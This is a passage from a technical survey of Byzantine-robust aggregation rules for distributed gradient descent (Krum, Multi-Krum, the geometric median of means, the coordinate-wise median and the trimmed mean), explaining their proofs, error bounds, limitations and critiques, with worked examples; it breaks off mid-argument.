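Here E is the expected value, and ⟨a, b⟩ is the scalar product, which multiplies the lengths of the two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. It is positive when the angle is less than 90 degrees, so condition (i) means that a small enough step against F lowers the loss on average.

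Suppose E F lies in a ball of radius r centred on the tip of g, where r is less than the length of g. The largest possible angle α between the two vectors then satisfies sin α = r/‖g‖. For instance, if r is half the length of g, α is 30 degrees.

Condition (ii) excludes rules whose output has the right direction on average but is occasionally very large, because one such step could move the parameters far from useful values. Both conditions concern averages over the honest workers' random samples, so the output can still point the wrong way in a single round.

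### The noise condition

Krum has this property only if the honest gradients are accurate enough. Blanchard and colleagues define σ so that dσ² is the expected squared distance between an honest gradient and g. The typical deviation of an honest gradient is then √d · σ, and their condition is

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖

where

η(n, f) = √( 2 · ( n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2) ) )

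When it holds, sin α equals the left side divided by the right side. For n = 20 and f = 6, the fraction inside the brackets is 540/6 = 90, so η = √208, or about 14.4. The typical deviation must therefore be less than 7% of the true gradient's length. If the deviation is 5%, then sin α is 0.72 and α is about 46 degrees.

| Byzantine workers out of 20 | η | Typical deviation must be below |
|---|---|---|
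| 0 | 6.3 | 15.8% of ‖g‖ |
| 3 | 8.1 | 12.4% of ‖g‖ |
| 6 | 14.4 | 6.9% of ‖g‖ |
| 8 | 28.4 | 3.5% of ‖g‖ |

If f is a fixed fraction of n below one half, η grows in proportion to n, so adding workers makes the condition stricter.

Larger mini-batches can help, because the deviation shrinks with the square root of their size. If the gradient on a single data point typically deviates from g by the length of g, and η² = 208, each worker needs a mini-batch of more than 208 points. If the deviation is ten times as large, each worker needs more than 20,800.

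### How the proof works

If Krum selects an honest vector, that vector's distance to other honest vectors is easy to bound, because the expected squared distance between two independent honest gradients is 2dσ². It is harder to analyse the case where Krum selects a Byzantine vector B, which an attacker may have built with full knowledge of the other vectors.

Krum can select B only if B's score is no higher than that of any honest worker i. So B must be close to its honest neighbours unless worker i's score is large. Some of worker i's neighbours may be Byzantine, but their distances from i are limited. Worker i has n − f − 2 neighbours among the n − 1 other vectors, which leaves f + 1 outside its neighbourhood. At least one of these is honest, and it is at least as far from i as any Byzantine neighbour is. Distances between honest vectors therefore bound every term in worker i's score, and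 so bound the distance from B to its honest neighbours. Blanchard and colleagues compare this to the way honest values bound the median.

The bound is crude. Krum selects only one vector per round, but the proof adds up the bounds for all n vectors that it might select, without weighting them by how often it selects each one. This is why η is as high as 6.3 for 20 workers even if none is Byzantine.

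One step of the proof also fails as written. Blanchard and colleagues replace g with the expected average of the selected vector's honest neighbours, reasoning that every honest gradient has expected value g. But these neighbours are chosen for being close to the selected vector, so their average can be biased. Suppose each honest gradient is 100 with probability 0.9 and 110 with probability 0.1, so g is 101, and six Byzantine workers out of 20 send 100. Krum will almost always select a 100 whose neighbours are all 100 too, so the expected average of the honest neighbours is about 100, not 101. The error does not invalidate Krum, since later researchers proved a stronger bound without this step.

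### What happens near a minimum

Blanchard and colleagues prove that training with Krum converges, even for non-convex loss functions. They assume a smooth, non-negative loss and step sizes γₜ whose sum is infinite, so that training can cover any distance, and whose squares have a finite sum, so that the effect of noise dies out. Steps of 1/t meet both requirements. The gradient must also point sufficiently outwards far from the origin, which prevents the parameters from drifting away for ever. Under these assumptions, the true gradient at wₜ tends to zero with probability 1.

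The theorem also assumes that the noise condition holds at every setting of the parameters, with the same α. At a minimum of the loss, the gradient g is zero, so the condition can hold there only if the noise is zero too. That happens if the model fits every data point so well that each point's gradient vanishes. Otherwise the noise remains as the gradient shrinks, and the condition fails before descent reaches the minimum.

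Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge this and give their theorem a weaker reading, in which the parameters reach a basin where ‖g‖ is at most η · √d · σ and the loss is "almost flat". Inside it, Byzantine workers can use the noise to bias the server's choice.

The basin around the minimum where Krum's guarantee does not hold can be wide. For a model with one parameter w and the loss w²/2, the gradient at w is w itself. If honest gradients typically deviate from it by 0.1, with n = 20 and f = 6, the guarantee ends once w is within 1.44 of the minimum. An average of 20 honest gradients would typically deviate by only 0.022, and plain gradient descent with shrinking steps would converge to the minimum itself.

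### The experiments and their reviewers

The March 2017 paper contained no experiments. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) added some in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, the version for the machine-learning conference NIPS that December. They trained a multilayer perceptron, a basic type of neural network, on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They also used spambase, a set of 4,601 emails labelled as spam or not spam. One third of the workers were Byzantine in the main test, and honest workers used mini-batches of only three data points. In one attack, the Byzantine workers had a good estimate of the true gradient and sent its opposite, multiplied by a large factor.

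Averaging failed under attack, but the model kept learning with Krum. It did so with mini-batches of three data points, whose gradients are unlikely to be accurate to within a few per cent. This suggests that the noise condition is much stricter than necessary for attacks like this one. But Krum easily rejects a hugely magnified vector, as it did the two values of 10 in the example. The difficult case in the proof is a Byzantine vector close enough to the honest ones for Krum to select it, and later attackers used such vectors.

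Without Byzantine workers, Krum did clearly worse than averaging. Two of the three reviews that NIPS published with *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017) discuss this gap. One reviewer asked how large it could become and whether it was bounded. Another wrote that Krum "lags far behind simple averaging" and voted against the paper both before and after the rebuttal. This reviewer argued that a practitioner would accept Krum only if at least a third of the workers would be Byzantine and the data would not fit on one machine, and could think of no such case.

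The objection about accuracy is sound, because Krum uses one worker's gradient per round and discards the rest. With 20 honest workers, the average has less than a quarter of the deviation of a single gradient, so a server running Krum uses 20 workers to get roughly the accuracy of one. The threshold of a third is less convincing. A single Byzantine worker can control an average, so whether Krum is worth the lost accuracy depends on how likely any attack is, not on whether a third of the workers will take part.

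Reviewers also objected to the size of the datasets. A single machine can easily train on MNIST or spambase, so the experiments only simulated a distributed problem. The most favourable of the three reviewers suggested a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, as a next step. The same reviewer pointed out that the experiment on mini-batch size stopped at round 500. With mini-batches of 100, that is 50,000 data points, less than one pass through MNIST. The reviewer's count is right for Krum, which uses only one worker's mini-batch in each round, but an average would have used n times as many points. The comparison therefore covers an early stage of training and does not show whether Krum would catch up later.

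### Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues had already proposed wasting fewer gradients by selecting m vectors and averaging them. In the March version, the server runs Krum, sets the winner aside, and repeats this on the remaining vectors until it has m winners. They sketched a proof that this procedure is (α, f)-resilient if n − m > 2f + 2 and n is large enough, but it multiplies the computation by m. They also mentioned a faster variant, in which the server computes the scores once and averages the m vectors with the lowest scores, but left its resilience as an open problem. Researchers now usually call this faster variant Multi-Krum.

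In the example with two values of 10, Multi-Krum with m = 5 selects the five honest values and outputs their mean, 1.03. If the Byzantine workers send 1.4 instead, the five lowest scores belong to 0.9, 1.0 and the three copies of 1.4, so the output is 1.22. This is closer to the honest mean than Krum's 1.4, but the average includes both Byzantine values. The NIPS experiments used m = n − f, which led a reviewer to ask how the server would know f.

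Georgios Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues took up the open problem in 2019 for AggregaThor, a training system that uses Multi-Krum. In its *Supplementary proofs*, they argue that Multi-Krum with m = n − f − 2 is (α, f)-resilient. They estimate that its speed relative to averaging, when no worker is Byzantine, is about √(m/n). For n = 20 and f = 6 this is 77%, compared with 22% when using a single gradient per round.

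The speed estimate is plausible, but the resilience proof has a gap. It follows the 2017 proof for Krum, except that it analyses the worst-scoring of the m selected vectors instead of the average that the server outputs. It then assumes that this vector's score is no higher than any honest worker's, which is true of the best-scoring vector but not necessarily of the worst.

A sounder proof came in February 2026. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, a paper that El Mhamdi also co-wrote, dropped the angle and measured robustness by a single number, the robustness coefficient. For an aggregation rule F, it is the largest possible value of

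‖F − ḡ‖² / ( the average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² over the honest workers )

where ḡ is the mean of the honest gradients. The maximum covers every choice of n vectors and every choice of which n − f of them are honest. If the coefficient is κ, the squared error is never more than κ times the spread of the honest gradients. This holds in every round, without any assumption about how workers obtained their data.

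Their proof starts from an overlap. Take any vector that Multi-Krum selects, together with its closest vectors, to make a group of n − f. The honest workers also number n − f, so the two groups must have at least n − 2f members in common. A selected vector with a low score is close to these honest members and so cannot be far from ḡ. The scores must be low because Multi-Krum chooses the m lowest ones, whose average is at most the average score of the honest vectors, and that is at most twice the honest spread. For Krum, the result is

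κ ≤ (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f) ≈ 5.83 · (n − f)/(n − 2f)

This limit is slightly below the bound of 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) that Youssef Allouah and others proved in 2023, according to Bareilles and colleagues. It also holds for Multi-Krum with any m up to n − f, but a lower limit applies when m is large. With n = 20 and f = 6, the lower limit applies from m = 12.

The new proof requires only n > 2f, but it uses a slightly different score. Bareilles and colleagues treat the two scores as equivalent, although the new one covers n − f − 1 other vectors, one more than in 2017. The extra vector can change the output. On the seven values with two tens, the new score selects 1.0 instead of 0.9.

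The bound also improves the noise condition. If the honest gradients are independent draws with expected value g, as in the 2017 analysis, then ḡ also has expected value g, so any bias in Krum's output comes from its distance to ḡ. For n = 20 and f = 6, this replaces the factor of 14.4 with about 3.1, so the typical deviation can be as much as 32% of the true gradient's length. The factor no longer grows with n if the fraction of Byzantine workers stays the same. Blanchard and colleagues had listed finding a smaller factor as an open question. The smaller factor narrows the basin around a minimum but does not eliminate it.

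No aggregation rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). An example with 20 workers shows why, and shows that Multi-Krum can exceed this minimum. Suppose six workers send −1, eight send 0 and six send just under 1. Either outer group could be Byzantine, so the safest output is about 0. Multi-Krum with m = 14 selects the zeros and the group near 1, because that group scores slightly lower than the group at −1, and outputs about 0.43. If the workers near 1 are Byzantine, the honest mean is about −0.43. The squared error is then three times the honest spread, compared with 0.75 times for an output of 0.

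| Limits on the robustness coefficient | n = 20, f = 6 | n = 100, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.8 to 10.2 | 1.2 to 6.6 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | 3.0 to 7.8 | 0.5 to 2.6 |
| Lowest possible for any rule | 0.75 | 0.125 |

Bareilles and colleagues document practitioners' preference for Multi-Krum in many published experiments. They see support for this preference in Multi-Krum's upper limits, which are lower than Krum's. The limits do not prove that Multi-Krum has a better worst case, because its upper limit is above Krum's lower limit for every n and f. Bareilles and colleagues leave open the exact coefficients of the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean.

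## The geometric median of means

Krum uses one worker's gradient per round and discards the rest. In May 2017, two months after the first Krum paper, *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) proposed a rule that uses all the gradients. The server averages them in batches and takes the geometric median of the batch averages. Lili Su had earlier worked with Vaidya on methods that trim gradients, but this estimator came from the problem of estimating a mean from honest data that occasionally contain enormous values.

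### Heavy tails

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose a variable is almost always 0, but once in a million draws it is 1,000 or −1,000, with equal probability. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation σ is 1. The average of N = 1,000 draws has a standard deviation of σ/√N, or about 0.03. But the draws have about a one in a thousand chance of including an extreme value, which makes the average wrong by 1, or 32 standard deviations. With normally distributed data, such an error would practically never happen.

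The median of means splits the N values into k batches, averages each batch and takes the median of the k averages. In the example, the extreme value distorts only the average of its own batch, so the median of the k averages is still 0.

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, compare the guarantees for the two estimators when the variance is finite but nothing else is known about the distribution. Let p be the probability of failure that one is willing to accept. With probability at least 1 − p, the error is at most

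- σ / √(Np) for the plain mean, and hardly any better guarantee is possible
- σ · √(32 · log(1/p) / N) for the median of means with k = 8 · log(1/p) batches, rounded up.

| Accepted probability of failure | Plain mean, in units of σ/√N | Median of means, in units of σ/√N | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 24 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 31.6 | 14.9 | 56 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 21.0 | 111 |

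If each batch holds m values, its average has a standard deviation of σ/√m, so by Chebyshev's inequality it differs from the true mean by more than 2σ/√m with probability at most 1/4. The median of the batch averages can be off by that much only if at least half of them are. With k independent batches, this happens with probability at most e^(−k/8).

The number of batches depends on p, so someone who wants more certainty has to compute a different estimate from the same data. Lugosi and Mendelson show that this is unavoidable unless one assumes more than a finite variance.

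Minsker (2013), in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, traces the idea to a book on optimisation by Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin. The English translation appeared in 1983, and a publication list from Georgia Tech dates the Russian original to 1979. Computer scientists used the same construction in randomised algorithms. Noga Alon, Yossi Matias and Mario Szegedy, for instance, used it to approximate summary statistics of a long sequence. None of this early work was about Byzantine workers, but an extreme value spoils the batch that contains it in the same way whether the value is accidental or deliberate.

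### Minsker's version for vectors

Nemirovski and Yudin also had a rule for vectors. Suppose each batch average is probably within some distance ε of the true mean. Their rule selects the first batch average that has more than half of the batch averages within 2ε of it. The selected vector is then very likely to be within 3ε of the true mean. Like Krum, this rule outputs one of its inputs, chosen by its closeness to the others. Its weakness is that the user has to know ε, although Minsker notes that one can instead use the smallest ε for which some batch average qualifies.

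Minsker's own method, published in a journal in 2015, takes the geometric median of the batch averages and does not need ε. He proved that the geometric median combines mediocre estimates into a reliable one. For instance, if 20 independent estimates each have a 10% chance of being more than ε from the truth, their geometric median has at most a 0.3% chance of being more than 1.3ε from it. The estimates do not have to be averages, so the theorem also covers regression and other statistical problems.

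He compared this with the coordinate-wise median of the batch averages. His guarantee for the coordinate-wise median has smaller constants, so it is better when the dimension d is small, but it slowly worsens as d grows. The geometric median has the better guarantee from d = 165 if a 10% chance of failure is acceptable, but only from d = 15,806 if the limit is 1%.

Two of Minsker's remarks are relevant to distributed learning. The theorem still holds, with a weaker probability, if some of the estimates are outliers "of arbitrary nature". Separate processors can also compute the estimates in parallel, so that only the median is left to compute at the end. Later work continued to extend the method's original use for heavy-tailed data. *Nonasymptotic Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation in Smooth Banach Spaces* (2024) contains a version of his guarantee for distributions with infinite variance.

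### Combining finished estimates

Feng, Xu and Mannor (2014), in *Distributed Robust Learning*, combined the two remarks. They split a dataset containing outliers across n machines, and each machine runs a robust learning method on its share to produce a complete estimate of the model. The machines communicate only once, when they send their estimates to one machine, which takes the geometric median of the estimates.

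Their main result concerns the breakdown point. Suppose n machines hold equal shares of the data, and the method that each machine runs breaks down when a fraction λ of its data are outliers. If the last step averaged the machines' results, an attacker could ruin the average by concentrating outliers on one machine, which takes λ/n of all the data. To ruin the geometric median, the attacker has to ruin half of the machines, which takes at least λ/2 of the data. With 100 machines and λ = 50%, these fractions are 0.5% and 25%.

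In simulations, Feng and colleagues spread a million data points over 100 machines and estimated the directions in which the data varied most. To imitate communication errors, they flipped the sign of 30% of the entries in a tenth of the estimates. The error was 0.31 when they combined the estimates with the geometric median and 0.78 when they averaged them. These results are evidence about accidental faults, since the researchers did not choose the flipped entries to do the most damage.

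A test on 50 million Flickr photographs is harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues report 0.56 for the geometric median and 0.59 for the average, and treat the lower number as a lower error. But they label the numbers MAP, which usually stands for mean average precision, where higher is better.

With only one round of communication, a Byzantine machine can send a false estimate only once, and the honest estimates are independent, as Minsker's theorem requires, because they come from separate data. But every machine needs enough data to estimate the whole model alone, so s must be much larger than d. Chen and colleagues considered this too restrictive for federated learning, where a phone may hold little data and the model may be large. Gradient descent lets machines with little data contribute to a shared model, but it takes many rounds of communication.

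### Batches of workers

Chen and colleagues divide the n workers into k batches of equal size before training starts. Honest workers send gradients computed over all s of their local data points. In each round, the server averages the gradients within each batch, takes the geometric median of the k averages and uses it for the gradient step.

With k = 1 this is ordinary gradient descent, and with k = n it is the geometric median of the individual gradients.

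The fault model is severe. Byzantine workers know all N = ns data points and any random choices that the server makes, and a different set of up to f workers may be Byzantine in every round. The server is assumed to know f. Each Byzantine worker can spoil at most one batch, so Chen and colleagues require

k ≥ 2(1 + ε)f

where ε is a small positive constant. This keeps the spoiled batches safely below half of the total.

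For example, suppose 12 workers, two of them Byzantine, are split into six batches of two, so k = 6 and ε = 1/2. The model has one parameter, and the true gradient is 1. Four batches contain only honest workers, and their averages are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2. Each of the other two batches contains one Byzantine worker, which sends a number that raises the batch average to 50. The mean of the six batch averages is 17.3, and their median is 1.1.

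### How far the median can move

The guarantee rests on a lemma about k points, of which a share of at most α is bad, where α is less than 1/2. If the other points, at least (1 − α)k of them, all lie within a distance r of some centre, then the geometric median lies within C · r of that centre, where

C = 2(1 − α) / (1 − 2α)

The bad points can be anywhere. To see why the lemma holds, compare the total distance to all the points from the centre with the total distance from a point y that is D away from the centre. Going from the centre to y brings each bad point closer by at most D. It takes each good point, which was within r of the centre, at least D − 2r further away. If there are g good points, the total distance therefore changes by at least

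g · (D − 2r) − (k − g) · D = (2g − k) · D − 2g · r

The geometric median minimizes the total distance, so if y is the median, this change cannot be positive. Hence D ≤ 2gr / (2g − k), which is at most Cr when g ≥ (1 − α)k.

Chen and colleagues suggest setting α halfway between f/k and 1/2. In the example f/k is 1/3, so α is 5/12 and C is 7. The lemma requires at least 3.5 of the six batches to be good, and four are. Their averages lie within r = 0.2 of the true gradient, so the lemma guarantees an error of at most 7 × 0.2 = 1.4, compared with an actual error of 0.1.

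Much of this gap comes from the simple proof. Minsker had already proved a sharper lemma for ordinary Euclidean distance by considering the angles at which the points pull on the median, and his constant for α = 5/12 is about 1.43. With the suggested α, the larger constant is C = 3 + 2/ε, which grows quickly when the server leaves little margin, from 7 at ε = 1/2 to 23 at ε = 1/10.

The simpler proof also covers approximate medians, which matters because a server usually cannot compute the geometric median exactly. The approximation error can be proportional to the length of the longest batch average, so a Byzantine worker could make the error large by sending an enormous vector, even though that vector would barely move an exact median. Chen and colleagues therefore have the server discard batch averages above a certain length before it computes the approximate median.

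### Reusing the same data

Minsker's theorem applies to the first round, when the parameters do not yet depend on the data. If the workers keep the same local data, the parameters depend on it from the second round on, and a Byzantine worker can exploit this. Suppose that, at any one setting of the parameters, a given batch has a 1% chance of producing an inaccurate gradient. Among 1,000 settings, ten on average will be bad for that batch, and somebody who knows all the data can work out which ones. Byzantine workers could send slightly false gradients in each round to steer training towards a setting where several honest batches are inaccurate at once. The 1% figure does not protect against this because it applies only to settings chosen in advance.

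Fresh data in every round would avoid the problem, as in Blanchard and colleagues' model, but workers with little data cannot supply it. Chen and colleagues instead prove that a batch average is accurate at all parameter settings simultaneously, a property called uniform convergence. It then makes no difference how the Byzantine workers influence the path of training. With high probability, every setting w satisfies

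error of the batch average at w ≤ a + b · ‖w − w\*‖

where w\* is the best setting, and a and b shrink as the batch holds more data. The error may grow with the distance from w\*, which does little harm because the true gradient also grows with this distance.

There are infinitely many settings, so the proof starts with a finite grid. It bounds the error at every grid point and adds up the probabilities of failure. If nearby settings have similar gradients, the bound extends to all the settings in between. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, so the probability of failure at each point must be extremely small. Covering a ball with a grid whose spacing is a tenth of the radius may take up to 30ᵈ points, which is about 6 × 10¹⁴ for ten parameters.

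This is why Chen and colleagues assume light tails, even though the estimator they brought to Byzantine learning was designed for heavy ones. They require the gradients of single data points to be sub-exponential, which roughly means that the probability of a deviation falls at least exponentially with its size. The chance that a batch average is inaccurate then falls exponentially with the amount of data, and an amount roughly proportional to d · log(N/k) is enough to outweigh the number of grid points. If they assumed only finite variance, Chebyshev's inequality would guarantee only that this chance falls in proportion to 1/N.

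*Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means* (Høgsgaard and Paudice, 2025) weakens this assumption in a related problem. It proves uniform convergence for a large class of functions, even if their variance is infinite. The proof requires only most of the batch averages to be accurate, which is enough for a median. The result covers real-valued functions and data without adversarial corruption, so it does not directly apply to gradients from Byzantine workers.

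The uniform bound must also hold for more batches than the lemma needs, because Byzantine workers can appear in different batches every round and corrupt any f of the accurate ones. Chen and colleagues therefore require (1 − α)k + f batches whose data would give accurate averages if all workers were honest. In the example this is 5.5 out of six, so all six must be accurate. With only five, the Byzantine workers could corrupt two and leave three good averages, too few for the lemma.

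### The error bound and its conditions

To turn accurate gradients into an accurate model, Chen and colleagues assume that the expected loss F is strongly convex and smooth. Strong convexity means that for some L > 0 and any two settings w and w′,

F(w′) ≥ F(w) + ⟨∇F(w), w′ − w⟩ + (L/2) · ‖w′ − w‖²

where ∇F is the gradient of F. The loss thus curves upwards at least as strongly as a bowl of fixed steepness, and has a single minimum w\*. Smoothness means that the gradient changes by at most M times the distance between two settings. With step size L/(2M²), a step along the true gradient multiplies the distance to w\* by at most √(1 − L²/(4M²)). The error of the aggregated gradient adds a little to the distance in every round, but each later step also shrinks what earlier rounds added, so the total stays bounded.

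If all honest data points are i.i.d. and each batch holds enough of them, then with high probability the distance to w\* falls exponentially until it is of order

√(dk/N), which becomes √(df/N) for k = 2(1 + ε)f

Without faults, the best possible error for a general problem with N data points and d parameters is of order √(d/N), so the Byzantine workers increase the bound by at most a factor of order √f. About log N rounds are enough to bring the error within this bound. Chen and colleagues contrast this with Blanchard and colleagues' theorem on Krum, which proves convergence but doesn't give its speed or the error of the final estimate.

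"Enough" data means that N/k must exceed a constant times C² · d · log(N/k). Only the batches have to meet this requirement, so workers could together train a model that none of them could estimate alone. For example, a thousand workers with a thousand data points each, grouped into 25 batches, have 40,000 points per batch. The condition still excludes models with more parameters than a batch has data points, which is often the case for neural networks.

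If a fixed fraction δ of the workers is Byzantine, substituting f = δn and N = ns reduces the bound to √(dδ/s). This does not depend on n, so adding workers does not improve the guarantee. Chen and colleagues suspected that better algorithms or a finer analysis could remove the factor √f, and Yin and colleagues proved a better rate in 2018.

In 2016, Ilias Diakonikolas and others, and Kevin Lai and others, published efficient algorithms in robust statistics for estimating a mean in high dimensions when an adversary controls a small fraction of the data. The geometric median fails at this task once that fraction is of order 1/√d, where d is the dimension. Chen and colleagues knew of these algorithms but thought it unclear how to use them in gradient descent, where the server needs an accurate gradient at every setting of the parameters.

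The paper contains no experiments, but Chen and colleagues check their assumptions for linear regression with normally distributed data. In this case, the distance to w\* shrinks under the theorem to 0.933 times its previous value each round, so it halves about every ten rounds. The check shows that the assumptions can all hold together, but one of them, strong convexity, requires a bowl-shaped loss, which linear regression has and neural networks generally lack.

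*Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) still assumes that all uncorrupted machines draw their data from the same distribution. It describes the geometric median as a way to combine the "weak" gradient estimates of many machines into a "strong" one.

### What batching costs

Averaging within batches reduces noise, but it also lets one Byzantine worker spoil the gradients of all the honest workers in its batch. With 60 workers in six batches of ten, three Byzantine workers (5% of the total) in separate batches control half of the batch averages and can push the geometric median as far as they like. The condition k ≥ 2(1 + ε)f rules out this choice of six batches. Without batching, the geometric median of the 60 gradients would withstand 29 Byzantine workers.

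Assigning the 60 workers to batches at random would not reliably prevent this. Three Byzantine workers would still land in three different batches 58% of the time. In the fault model of Chen and colleagues, the attacker also knows the assignment and can choose which workers to corrupt.

With more batches, the method tolerates more Byzantine workers, but the error bound of order √(dk/N) grows with k. Chen and colleagues call this a trade-off and add that it may be an artefact of their proof. A simple calculation with one parameter and normally distributed noise supports their suspicion. Suppose two Byzantine workers in separate batches both send huge positive numbers. The last column of the table shows how far they shift the median on average, in standard deviations of the mean of all 60 gradients when every worker is honest.

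| Batches | Workers per batch | Byzantine workers tolerated | Error bound relative to one batch | Shift caused by two Byzantine workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 1 | unlimited |
| 6 | 10 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| 60 | 1 | 29 | 7.7 | 0.3 |

The bound gets worse down the table, but the damage gets smaller. With six batches, two Byzantine workers spoil a third of the averages, and the median moves well into the upper half of the four unspoiled ones. With 60 batches, each a single gradient, they spoil only a thirtieth. Individual gradients are noisier than batch averages, but this matters less than the smaller share of spoiled values.

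The median also loses little accuracy when all workers are honest. Lugosi and Mendelson cite a result by Stanislav Minsker and Nate Strawn for single numbers whose distribution has a finite third moment, a somewhat stronger condition than finite variance. If the number of batches grows more slowly than √N, the standard deviation of the median of means approaches √(π/2), or about 1.25, times that of the plain mean, a factor that does not depend on the number of batches.

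Batching helps when the noise is skewed, because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean, and averaging makes the distribution more symmetric. In Minsker and Strawn's bound, the term for this bias is proportional to k/N. But each worker has already averaged the gradients of its s data points, so the median of the unbatched gradients is already a median of means, with each worker as a batch. Further averaging by the server helps mainly when workers hold very little data.

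## The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

Chen and colleagues suspected that their error bound for the geometric median of means was larger than necessary. One of them, Yudong Chen, returned to the question with Dong Yin, Kannan Ramchandran and Peter Bartlett. In March 2018, Yin and colleagues derived the smallest error that any algorithm can guarantee when a fraction δ of the workers is Byzantine. They proved that if the server takes a trimmed mean of each gradient component, gradient descent achieves this error for strongly convex losses, up to constants, logarithms and factors of d. Taking the median of each component gives nearly as small an error and requires weaker assumptions.

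### The smallest possible error

Suppose each of n workers holds s data points, and measure errors in standard deviations of a single data point. For strongly convex losses, the error of any algorithm is at least of order

δ/√s + 1/√(ns)

The term 1/√(ns) is the error that remains even if all workers are honest, because ns data points determine a mean only to within about 1/√(ns). The term δ/√s is the error that Byzantine workers can cause no matter what the server computes. An honest worker's average is typically off by 1/√s, and the Byzantine workers can hide an error of about δ times that size. Adding workers does not shrink this term if the Byzantine fraction stays the same, but giving each worker more data does.

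Yin and colleagues prove the bound for the task of estimating the mean of a normal distribution. This is a special case of training, because the mean is the point that minimises the expected squared distance to the data. In their argument, each worker is Byzantine with probability δ, independently of the others, and the server may see all the data. Let P₁ and P₂ be the distributions of an honest worker's s data points under two possible values of the mean. If P₁ is the true one, the Byzantine workers draw their data from a distribution Q₁ that covers the places where P₂ is more likely than P₁. If P₂ is true, they use a Q₂ that covers the places where P₁ is more likely. When the two means are close enough, the Byzantine workers can fill in the differences exactly:

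(1 − δ) · P₁ + δ · Q₁ = (1 − δ) · P₂ + δ · Q₂

The server's data then have the same distribution in both cases, so the server cannot tell which mean is correct. The two means can be at least 2δ/√s apart. For δ = 0.1 and s = 10,000, the exact distance is 0.0028, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.0014 in one of the two cases.

Each side of the equation is Huber's contamination model with whole workers in place of single observations, and Yin and colleagues credit the argument to earlier work on robust mean estimation. The Byzantine workers in this argument do not collude or look at other workers' data, but the trimmed mean's guarantee holds even against workers who do both. So for this kind of problem, collusion and complete knowledge can increase the unavoidable damage only by constant factors, logarithmic factors and factors of d.

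### The two algorithms

Both algorithms change only the averaging step. For each component of the gradient, the server either takes the median of the n values received, or drops the βn largest and βn smallest and averages the rest. The trimming level β must be less than 1/2 and at least δ, the fraction of Byzantine workers, so the trimmed mean, unlike the median, requires the server to have an upper bound on δ.

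The server takes a step of size 1/L, where L is the smoothness constant of the expected loss. If the step leads outside the bounded region the designer chose for the parameters, the server moves them to the nearest point inside it. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026) still uses both rules in the same form.

For strongly convex losses, the parameters converge as in Chen and colleagues' analysis, until their distance from the best values is proportional to the error of the aggregated gradient. The model's accuracy therefore depends on how far the median or trimmed mean can be from the true gradient. Yin and colleagues bound this distance using the same kind of grid.

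Their results also cover non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, but guarantee only that in at least one round the norm of the true gradient is at most about the error in the aggregated gradient. The parameters in that round may be near a minimum or some other point where the loss is flat. The lower bound does not apply to these losses.

### What trimming guarantees

If β is at least δ, any Byzantine value that survives the trimming lies between two honest values. Suppose that, in one component, the average of the honest values is within t of the true gradient, and even the least accurate honest value is within r of it. Trimming removes at most 2βn honest values, and at most βn Byzantine values survive. The server's sum therefore differs from the honest sum by at most 3βn values, each within r of the truth. After trimming, the server divides by (1 − 2β)n, so the error is at most

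(t + 3βr) / (1 − 2β)

In the earlier example with seven workers, the honest values are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.15 and 1.4, and two Byzantine workers send 10. If the true gradient is 1, then t = 0.03, r = 0.4 and β = 2/7. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.87 on the error, and the actual error is 0.18.

Up to logarithmic factors, t is of order 1/√(ns) and r is of order 1/√s, which gives an error of order β/√s + 1/√(ns). This matches the lower bound if β is δ or a constant multiple of δ.

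The proof needs light tails because r depends on the worst honest worker. If gradients have heavy tails, at least one of many workers is likely to be far off. Yin and colleagues therefore assume that each component of a data point's gradient is sub-exponential, as Chen and colleagues had assumed for their method. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) contains a version of the same lemma in which the honest workers may have different expected values.

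### Why a median of averages is biased

Averaging data points from a skewed distribution brings the median closer to the mean, but a difference remains. An exponential distribution with mean 1, in which small values are common and a few are large, has a median of 0.69. The average of ten data points from this distribution has a median of 0.967, and the average of 100 has a median of 0.997. For an average of s points, the median is below the mean by about 1/(3s).

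This difference also appears when a server takes the median of many workers' averages. With 1,000 honest workers and ten data points each, the plain mean is typically off by 0.01, while the median settles near 0.967, which is 0.033 too low, and adding workers does not remove this error. With s data points per worker, the bias is of order 1/s because it is proportional to the product of the skewness and standard deviation of a worker's average, which both shrink like 1/√s.

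Trimming causes the same kind of bias, but the bias is smaller when the server trims less. In this example it is about 0.019 for β = 10% and 0.004 for β = 1%. A server that expects few Byzantine workers can therefore keep the bias small by choosing a small β. The median doesn't allow this because it always discards everything but the middle.

Earlier analyses of the median were too coarse to detect this bias. An argument that shows only that most of the averages lie within a distance such as 2/√s of the truth cannot prove an error bound below the order of 1/√s, the accuracy of one worker, however many workers there are and even if all are honest. Minsker and Strawn gave a finer argument for data without Byzantine workers in *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation* (2017), and Yin and colleagues adapted it.

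The finer argument counts how many averages lie on each side of a point. A worker's average has a nearly normal distribution, and close to its centre the normal curve has a height of about 0.4. Moving a tenth of a standard deviation away from the true mean therefore changes the proportion of averages below that point from 50% to about 54%. In the other direction, anything that disturbs the proportion by a small amount p moves the median by about 2.5p standard deviations. There are three such disturbances:

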